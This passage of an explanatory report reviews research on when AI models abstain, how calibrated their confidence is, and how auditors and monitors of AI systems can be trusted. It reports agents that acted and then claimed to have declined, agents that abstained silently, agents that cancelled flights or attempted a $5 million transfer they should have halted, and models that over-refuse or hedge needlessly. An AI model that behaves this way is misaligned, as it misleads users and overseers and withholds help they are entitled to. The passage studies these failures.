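| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out.

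When the prompt stated the rule, the models usually abstained more as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, this raised the average scores of all four; Grok 4's, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With penalties of 3 and 9, the models without the safeguard still answered far too often, and every one scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training in four families. In some prompts Moon also added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained, on average, on 500 trivia questions:

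| Stated threshold | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The extra line had a large effect on abstention, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less when the penalty for an error went up. With it, they already abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, so they had little room to abstain more. But Microsoft's Phi-4, a larger model that Moon also tested, abstained on only 38% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 41% at 0.9.

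Moon then checked whether the models could apply the rule if they didn't have to estimate their own chances. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it. If the probability was 80%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it perfectly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored much higher, at 0.46, but when it wasn't given the probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

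Separate software followed the threshold better. It took each model's P(True), corrected it using graded answers, and released the answer only if the corrected value exceeded t. At a threshold of 0.5 it released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. At 0.9 it released 4%, and 89% were right. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure subjects, the software did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than a system that never answered. Like the hospital's assessor, the software was valid only within its own domain.

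These results come from one independent researcher's tests of fairly small models, and the frontier models did react to the threshold. Even so, Moon's tests give a good reason not to judge a model by how often it abstains. Ling and colleagues had already found that models often choose "Unknown" because the prompt offers it. If a hospital's system declines 91% of difficult questions, the system may be cautious, or the hospital's prompt may be making it decline almost anything.

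### Questions that have no answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, whether or not a model has learned it. AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, combines 20 datasets and contains about 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some rest on a false premise, some concern facts that nobody knows, and some are math problems with necessary information removed. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining.

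They also found that training models to reason step by step reduced correct abstention by 24% on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. The argument from incentives plausibly explains this. Developers usually train reasoning by rewarding correct final answers to solvable problems, so the model practises producing answers but not recognising when a problem can't be solved. A carefully written prompt made the models abstain more, but this is weak evidence that they had become better at recognising such problems, because wording strongly affected the models in Moon's tests.

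*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that access to a search engine improved models' answers to questions that have answers, but made the models worse at abstaining on questions that don't. The models tended to keep searching after it stopped being useful. They abstained more reliably when the results included evidence that the question had no answer. For example, a doctor's question about an unreported side effect might bring up ten pages about similar drugs, and a model could build a convincing answer from them that none of the pages supports.

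### Agents that should not act

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send emails or book flights, so failing to abstain can mean doing something that nobody can undo. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single changed detail in the other should make it refuse or ask for clarification. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that the 2024 version of a policy document is the approved one before writing a briefing on it, but in the second task the official register lists the 2025 version.

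An agent can't score well by always acting or always refusing, because either policy gets one version of every pair wrong. An agent that decided at random would get at most 25% of the pairs right on average. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted but only 59.1% of those where they should have abstained.

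The two leading models had the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of those that called for restraint, while Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. Success at one version of a task barely predicted success at the other, and the slight relationship between them was mostly negative. Better performance at ordinary tasks therefore doesn't necessarily bring better judgement about when to stop.

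Agents did best when they lacked a tool they needed, getting 67% of pairs right on average, and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted, getting 28% right. A missing tool often forces an agent to stop, but an agent can ignore conflicting evidence and carry on. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned information that should have stopped the agent. The possibility of lasting harm made little difference. Agents refused in 63% of tasks that would change something and 62% of tasks that only asked for information.

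Liu and colleagues sorted the results of the tasks that called for abstention by what the agent did and what it told the user:

| Result | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Successful abstention | 59.9% | The agent held back and explained or asked |
| Silent abstention | 17.8% | The agent held back but didn't tell the user it was declining |
| No abstention | 19.7% | The agent delivered a result it should have withheld |
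| Abstention after the fact | 2.6% | The agent acted and then claimed to have declined |

A model that abstains silently acts on a limit without reporting it, so the user may not find out for days that the model never sent the email. The last category is rarer but worse, because the model's report is false. In one task, several models cancelled a flight before detecting a contradiction in the rebooking instructions. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and only the simulated account's low balance prevented the payment.

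Language models wrote the tasks, and another language model judged the agents' replies, so some of the measured failures may come from faults in the test. Three people who reviewed 100 of the pairs considered 94% to 98% of them well designed. This suggests bad tasks account for a few percentage points at most, far less than the gap between 59.5% and a perfect score. Each agent attempted each task only once, so small differences between models are unreliable.

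### Training models to state their confidence

If right-or-wrong rewards produce guessing, a natural remedy is to change the reward. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give a confidence q along with its answer. During training, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

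The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. If that chance is 70%, the model receives an average reward of 0.49 for stating 70% confidence, compared with 0.45 for stating 50% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

The same reward also favours accuracy. When q equals p, the formula reduces to p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always gets a higher average reward. A common alternative penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, lacks this property. With that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would get 0. A model could therefore gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues avoid this by using a penalty that can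 never exceed 1.

They report much better calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. The method needs graded answers, so it is easiest to apply where the correct answers are already known.

Moon's experiments show how this general kind of training can fail. Moon trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to state corrected estimates of its own accuracy, without using Damani and colleagues' reward. In two of three attempts, the model learned to state 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. This brought its average confidence closer to its average accuracy, but a doctor could no longer use the stated confidence to tell a good answer from a bad one. The same training worked better on a Qwen model, which learned to use 14 different confidence levels.

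Moon also trained OLMo 3 to decide for itself whether to answer, using prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 17% of questions at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, although it should have answered more often at the lower threshold. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but over 90% when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words". Training on four thresholds instead of two put the answer rates in the right order, but the model remained just as sensitive to that sentence. Developers who train a model to abstain therefore need to test it with prompts that differ from the training prompts.

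### What developers ask for, and the cost of too much caution

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version gives only a vague ranking, in which a right answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. It also ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one.

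A ranking doesn't determine when a model should answer, because it doesn't give the size of the differences. The two sets of scores below are invented, and both respect OpenAI's order:

| | Confident and right | Hedged and right | No answer | Hedged and wrong | Confident and wrong | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores A | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −1 | −4 | Abstain below 63%, hedge from 63% to 88%, be confident above 88% |
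| Scores B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | −4 | Abstain below 36%, hedge from 36% to 97%, be confident above 97% |

With the second set, a model would attach the same hedge to answers with a 40% chance of being right and to answers with a 95% chance, so a doctor would learn little from the hedge. The ranking therefore allows a model to hedge almost everything, which is the usual complaint about cautious chatbots. More precise wording, such as "probably" for one range and "possibly" for another, would reduce the problem.

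The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, includes calibration as an explicit standard. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Unhelpful caution also counts as a real harm, and Claude should avoid needless caveats and vague answers. This is a better standard than a ranking, since it rules out excessive hedging as well as overconfidence. But it depends on the model having a usable estimate of its own accuracy, and the experiments on stated confidence suggest that models often don't have one or don't use it.

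Safety training can also make models too cautious. Liu and colleagues cite two earlier benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, on which models trained to refuse harmful requests also refused harmless ones that look similar. For example, a model might decline to explain how to "kill" a computer program. Such a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly, so counting it as an admission of ignorance would make the model look better at recognising its limits than it is.

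Needless abstention also withholds correct answers. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of Moon's 500 questions. When a different prompt required it to answer, it got 32% of those 483 right, or about 155 questions. The model may have had no good way to tell these from the other 328. But Moon's separate threshold identified many answers worth giving across the 12 models as a group, so at least some of the abstentions were unnecessary.

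When a test penalizes wrong answers, a model can outscore others by never answering, because it always scores zero. A score of zero beat all four frontier models when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. A test that aims to reward honest abstention should therefore also report how many questions the model answered and how many right answers it withheld.

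## Systems that audit other systems

Liu and colleagues and Woo and colleagues both used language models as auditors to judge other models' work, and some of those judgments were probably wrong. A hospital that uses one model to assess another has the same problem of deciding when to believe the assessment.

### The self-application argument

Suppose the hospital buys an auditing program, which examines the mortality model and returns the verdict "Unsafe: this model doesn't report its limits". The model's developers could reply as follows:

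1. The verdict assumes that people shouldn't rely on an output unless they learn when it may be invalid.
2. The verdict is itself an output that people rely on.
3. The verdict may be invalid in some cases.
4. So people shouldn't rely on the verdict unless the auditing program reports its own limits.

This argument concerns only whether the hospital is justified in relying on the verdict, not whether the verdict is true. An auditor with hidden limits can still be right about the mortality model, just as a smoker can be right that smoking is harmful.

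The principle in the first premise is too broad, as the thermometer and its leaflet show. A narrower principle would cover only systems like the mortality model, which take varied inputs that users can't check and whose mistakes have serious consequences. Most auditing programs fit this description. They must handle whatever another system produces, customers buy them because they can't check for themselves, and one wrong verdict can affect every patient.

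The second premise fails if the hospital treats the verdict only as a lead for a person to investigate. But a person who investigates only the program's warnings won't look for the faults it missed, so the hospital still relies on the program whenever it raises no warning.

The third premise is true of any auditor that learns from data. It matters less for a simple program that checks whether the screen showed a flag for every patient under 40. That program could also fail, for instance if its input file were incomplete, but its developers could describe its main limits in a sentence.

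### Whether a track record is enough

The auditor's developers might answer that a good track record is enough for the hospital to trust the auditor, just as doctors trusted thermometers because the thermometers had worked before.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) compiled such a record for 54 language models. Each model marked 1,994 answers against reference answers, and three people marked the same answers. The marks of 36 models correlated with the average human marks at 0.80 or higher. But a judge can correlate highly with people and still mark too harshly. In an example from the paper, a judge whose marks are always 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but agrees only moderately with people on the actual marks.

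Han and colleagues therefore also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of cases in which two markers agree and P_e is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 88% of answers and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is 0.48/0.60 = 0.80, which is about the average for two of the human markers. By this measure, 27 of the 54 models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another, or better. The exact number depends on where one draws the line. A stricter cut-off would have admitted 18 models and a looser one 33.

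This is good evidence that many models can grade an answer when given the correct one, but much weaker evidence about harder judgements. Han and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, JudgeBench, on which many strong models did only slightly better than chance at picking the correct answer from difficult pairs.

A track record can therefore be enough for a narrow task that stays the same. For other tasks, someone has to decide whether the new case resembles the old ones, which requires knowing the auditor's domain of validity. The reply works for the thermometer partly because human bodies stay much the same, but auditors of AI systems often face new cases because the systems they audit keep changing.

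### Who checks the checker

The hospital could buy a second auditor to check the first, but the second would need checking too. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, raise this problem for setups in which one AI model monitors another that may try to get around its safeguards. They propose treating auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates the risk that a system breaks a stated constraint and includes the uncertainty in that estimate.

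Vadlamani and colleagues' proposal gives the auditor's verdicts an error rate, but people still have to choose the constraint. They recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants because its false-alarm rate differed by race. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Both sides used the same data, and more precise statistics would not have settled which standard of fairness mattered.

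The regress of auditors needing auditors does little harm if it ends in something people can trust without another auditor of the same kind. It can end in human judgement on a sample of cases, a check that is unlikely to share the audited system's mistakes, or a verdict so narrow that anyone with the records can verify it.

### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use human judgement on a sample. In their setting, a language model compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The user chooses an acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the method aims to guarantee that

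P(the judge agrees with people, given that it returns a verdict) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee may itself be false with a small probability δ.

The method needs a measure of the judge's confidence. GPT-4 was badly overconfident both when Jung and colleagues asked how confident it was and when they used the probability it gave to its verdict. They replaced these measures with simulated annotators. They showed the model five comparisons by one real person and asked it to predict that person's verdict on the new pair, then did the same for four other people. They averaged the five probabilities to get the model's confidence. If the model gives response A probabilities of 90%, 80%, 90%, 40% and 70%, it picks A with 74% confidence.

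On one set of comparisons, the "simulated annotators" method reduced GPT-4's average calibration error from about 22 percentage points to 9.5. When Jung and colleagues replaced the human verdicts in the examples with random ones, the error still fell to 11.3 points. Most of the improvement on these data therefore doesn't depend on imitating real people, so the method's name may overstate what it does.

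The next step is to set a threshold, using about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. The method starts with a very high threshold and calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm does. If the bound is no higher than α, it tries a slightly lower threshold, and it stops at the first failure. The numbers below are invented, with α at 20% and δ at 10%:

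| Threshold | Cases judged | Disagreements with people | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 2 | 5% | 13% | Pass |
| 85% | 100 | 13 | 13% | 18% | Pass |
| 75% | 150 | 26 | 17% | 22% | Fail |

The judge would use the 85% threshold. At 75% its observed rate was also below 20%, but that could have been luck. Unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv, Jung and colleagues don't have to divide δ among the thresholds, because they fix the order of the tests in advance. The guarantee is false only if the first threshold that is really too low passes its test by chance, which happens with probability at most δ.

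Cases below the threshold go to a stronger judge. In the main experiments, the small model Mistral-7B judged each pair first. If it wasn't confident enough, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 wasn't either, to GPT-4. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough, the system returns no verdict. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the cases that earlier judges left undecided, and the three judges share δ equally.

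On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of pairs when it had to judge all of them. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade judged 63.2% of the pairs, and GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the verdicts. Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 random divisions of the data, and agreement reached the target in 91.0% of them, consistent with the guarantee for a δ of 10%. But a hospital would calibrate the judges only once, and it wouldn't know if that calibration had missed the target.

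Whether the cascade saves money depends on the number of simulated annotators. With five, it cost nearly three times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still met the target in 90.3% of the runs.

The cascade's abstentions also seem sensible, because people disagreed more on the pairs it declined to judge. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the pairs it judged.

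The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the 500 in the sample. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating the judges on responses from some chatbots and applying them to responses from others. The cascade still met its targets in over 90% of runs, though it judged 55.4% of pairs at the 85% target and only 31.8% at the 90% target. This is encouraging, but the requests still came from the same website, so the test doesn't show what would happen with medical notes, or with a chatbot that had learned to write what the judge prefers.

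The guarantee is also about agreement with people, who may be wrong. In one example from the paper, the cheapest judge and all the annotators chose a longer answer about the inventor Nikola Tesla that referred to him as "she". If doctors in the sample preferred fluent explanations that contained false claims, the judge could satisfy its guarantee by choosing those explanations too.

### When people copy the auditor

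Human judgement can stop the regress only if it is independent of the auditor. The annotators in *Trust or Escalate* didn't see the judge's verdict, but people who work with an auditing tool usually see its verdicts. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to look for failures in a shopping assistant, with and without AI agents. One agent suggested requests that might cause a failure, another assessed the assistant's replies, and a third drafted a report.

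With this help, the share of attempts that people recorded as successful rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. When the assessing agent flagged a failure, people recorded the same category of failure 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. The agents may have been right, but the study had no independent assessment of the replies, so people may have recorded some of the extra failures only because an agent suggested them. A hospital that wants to test its auditor should therefore have people record their own judgement on a sample before they see the auditor's.

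Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems. The practitioners wanted the auditing agents themselves to be evaluated and kept up to date. One said the job had changed from attacking systems to managing the agents that attack them. They asked when the developers had last updated the agent's attack methods, why it had suggested a particular request, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. One worried that the agent's suggestions would be too similar to one another. Four people are too few to represent the profession, but their questions are about the auditor's domain of validity, and the tool didn't answer them.

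### Grading an auditor's independence

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that the audited system and its auditor each miss 10% of faults. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss a fault is

p² + ρp(1 − p), with p = 0.1.

If a system and its auditor each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss the same 1% of faults, so the auditor catches 90% of those the system missed. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 5.5%, and the auditor catches 45% of those the system missed. With a correlation of 1, it catches none of them.

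Adding more auditors doesn't solve this. If the opinions of any two auditors have correlation ρ, then n auditors are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions, which never exceeds 1/ρ. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a study in which nine language-model judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

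Professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not, and look mainly at who pays and controls it. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose three grades from 0 to 3 instead:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited system | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, instructions and tools | The system itself |
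| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the organisation pays | At most a cloud host | The provider, by inventing records before signing them |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No learned component | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

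An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator's own auditor runs the same model as the system it audits and trusts that system's account of events, the audit gets grade 0. If a developer won't disclose which model an auditor uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. The same table applies when the auditor is an AI agent, which puts the self-application argument into practice.

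Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how much each kind of independence helps. In their model, an internal team that reads the provider's logs and uses a second agent from the audited agent's model family finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. An internal team with different models and tamper-proof records finds and reports at least 51.6% of every type of fault, while an outside firm that uses the audited agent's model family finds and reports only 8.9% of some types.

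These figures are based on assumptions, not measurements. The 5.9% assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, which lets it catch 9.9% of the missed faults, and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The conclusion that using a different model matters more than using an outside firm follows largely from the first assumption. A different model may also make the same mistakes, since some cases are hard for any auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that, in their model, some audits below their proposed minimum for high-risk systems do better than audits that just meet it. The grades are a useful list of questions to ask about an auditor, but nobody has yet shown how well they predict the faults it will find.

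### Claims that records can settle

People need to trust an auditor less if its verdict is about something they can look up. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable if four things are settled before the verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records used to judge it and who writes them, and the rule for judging it. The claim that an agent is safe meets none of these conditions.

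Zhao uses the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. The auditable version of the claim is that in March, a person approved every external email with an attachment before it was sent, and that a record of each approval names the recipient and the file. The agent, the server that grants permissions and the mail gateway each keep a separate log. The verdict on the claim can be "supported", "contradicted" or, if the records don't settle it, "undecidable".

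Four emails show how the rule works:

- All three logs agree about one email, and a person approved it in advance, so it complies.
- For another, the agent's chat window recorded a click on "confirm", but the server's complete log contains no approval. This email breaks the policy, and one such case is enough to contradict the whole claim.
- The server lost its log for the hour in which a third email went out. A missing record isn't proof of a missing approval, so this email is undecidable.
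- The gateway shows a fourth email that the agent's log doesn't mention. A person may have sent it from the same account, so it is undecidable too.

It takes much more to support a claim than to contradict it. Suppose an auditor has only the agent's log, and every email in it complies. The log would look the same if the agent had sent another email without approval and hadn't recorded it, so no reliable rule that uses only this log can return "supported". A digital signature doesn't help, because it protects recorded entries but can't reveal a missing one. Zhao cites an experiment in which a protected log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

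By answering "undecidable", the auditor reports a limit, which is useful because it also names the missing record. The hospital could use the method to check that its software flagged every patient under 40 last month, by comparing the admissions list with a separate log of what appeared on doctors' screens, but not to check that the flags were enough to keep patients safe. Zhao acknowledges that these records can't settle whether rules about meaning were followed, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information. The method is also untested, since the emails are invented.

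### Automated security audits in Germany

A test of automated security audits suggests why a third verdict may be needed. IT-Grundschutz is a method for securing an organisation's computers, published by the German Federal Office for Information Security. Muth and Margraf (2026), in *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, had language-model agents carry out the main steps of an audit for RecPlast, a fictitious manufacturer for which the office has published a complete set of documents and answers. One of the models was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic:

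| Task | Share of the correct items it found | Share of its proposals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| List the company's systems, rooms and processes | 57% | 41% |
| Work out which depend on which | 70% | 44% |
| Match them to the standard's security modules | 75% | 39% |

Muth and Margraf call the models' extraction of information excellent, which seems generous. But they give a good reason to tolerate the extra proposals. A professional auditor told them that deleting a wrong item takes little time, whereas a device the models omit may stay unprotected.

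The last step was to decide whether RecPlast met each of 3,497 requirements. The possible answers were "yes", "no", "partially" and "dispensable", and the best model, GPT-4.1, was right 32% of the time. The correct answer was "yes" for 2,854 requirements, so a program that always returned "yes" would have scored 82%, but it would have missed all 97 requirements the company had failed. GPT-4.1 answered "no" 1,634 times, so at least 1,537 of those answers were wrong.

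Muth and Margraf conclude that a person must make the final decision on every requirement, because language models are probabilistic and the standard requires definite verdicts. Their results support this conclusion better than they support the explanation, since random variation would not make a model answer "no" 17 times too often. Muth and Margraf also observe that the models couldn't distinguish proof that a measure was in place from a mere mention of it. If the documents didn't contain enough proof, the right answer was "undecidable", but the models didn't have that option and may have used "no" instead. It would be easy to rerun the test with "undecidable" as a fifth answer. The models were also fairly small or old by 2026 standards, so stronger ones may do better.

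### A measurement that reports its own ceiling

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths.

The estimate becomes fragile when a model can do most of the tasks. Suppose a model completes 90% of four-hour tasks, and the longest tasks in the test are 20 that take eight hours. The usual S-shaped curve, drawn through these two points, gives the following horizons:

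| Eight-hour tasks completed | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 16 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 26 hours |
| 17 of 20 | 108 hours |

In this invented example, two more successes make the horizon almost seven times as long. METR uses many more tasks, but few of them take 16 hours or more. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it gave the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". In June it gave three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said the figures weren't robust.

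A single value for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been easier to quote, but readers couldn't have known how much it depended on METR's choices. METR's staff had to report this limit because the curve returns 108 hours in the same way it returns 16, with no warning attached. Here METR meets the weak form of the legitimacy thesis with a well-placed document. This works because METR publishes a few results at a time and its experts examine each one. A hospital that runs an auditor on thousands of outputs a day would need software to attach the "at least".

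Such software can be simple when an instrument has a fixed upper limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that monitored 3,413 web addresses and stopped reading any page at 8,388,608 bytes. For 74 addresses, the recorded page was exactly that long, a clear sign that the service had read only part of it. A signature on such a record would prove that nobody had altered it, but a reader could still mistake part of a page for the whole. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation was complete, which cases it came from, and which cases the auditor left out and why.

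### Diagnostics that work equally well on random networks

Some diagnostic tools give no sign that they have reached their limits. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer. If a network classifies a photograph as a bird, the map might outline the bird's head and wings, and a viewer might conclude that the network used the right parts of the image.

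In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of saliency map by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explained the original network's answer should change completely. Some kinds did, but others, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed and still outlined the object in the image. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar pictures. The maps had looked convincing because they showed the outlines that people expected to see.

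Something similar happened with a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity into features. Ferrando and colleagues used such features to study familiar and unfamiliar names. Researchers often score a feature by having another language model describe it, then checking how well the description predicts when the feature is active. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied this procedure to language models with random weights, and the features scored about as well as those from trained models. Some of the patterns in text probably survive in a random network. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

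Ferrando and colleagues had better evidence, because strengthening the features they identified changed whether the model declined to answer. The random-weights test can expose a limit in a tool that no single picture or score would reveal, though a tool that passes may still be wrong about a trained network. A hospital that wants to use saliency maps with its X-ray model can ask the vendor to make the same maps from a copy of the model with random weights. If those maps still highlight the lungs, the original maps give the radiologist no reason to trust the diagnosis.

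## Whether reports of limits help the people who receive them

An accurate warning beside the hospital software's 4% would benefit the patient only if the doctor understood it and acted on it. Health workers seem to want something like this. In the interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI systems that give wrong answers with confidence. A surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes are easier to catch than an AI's, partly because colleagues can hear the doubt in the junior's voice.

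### Hedges in front of medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. The participants could search the web. One group worked without AI. The other three also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For two of these three groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

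| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges improved overall accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. People without AI were the most accurate, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

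The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to consult other sources. When an answer began with a first-person hedge, 34% of people reported doing their own web search, compared with 23% when it didn't, and fewer said they had relied on the AI.

But Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right. It only made people more cautious, and caution has a cost when the answer is right. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a system that is right with probability a, a hedge would change its users' accuracy by

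8.4(1 − a) − 3.7a points,

which is positive only if a is below about 69%. A system that was right 90% of the time and hedged every answer would make its users about 2.5 points less accurate. The estimates behind this are rough, but they show why a hedge should depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can judge from a model's text how likely its answer is to be right. They showed 301 people answers from three language models, and each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was correct. The readers didn't see the models' internal confidence, which for trivia questions was P(True).

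The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their accuracy that their explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them any better at spotting wrong answers.

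In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the phrase matched that confidence. In this sample, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Readers also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and the matched wording didn't make their answers more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't necessarily give a reader a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could search for one, which probably explains why hedges helped them.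 The doctor with the 23-year-old can similarly order tests or ask a colleague if there is time.

The wording of a hedge also affects how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% after either "I am sure it's" or "It's most likely", so some hedges may have no effect. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. A developer's rule that a model should hedge when unsure is therefore incomplete unless somebody tests the wording on readers.

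These experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, and readers' habits may have changed since. Researchers are also working on other formats, such as the factuality indicators for chatbots in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026).

### When the system withholds a prediction

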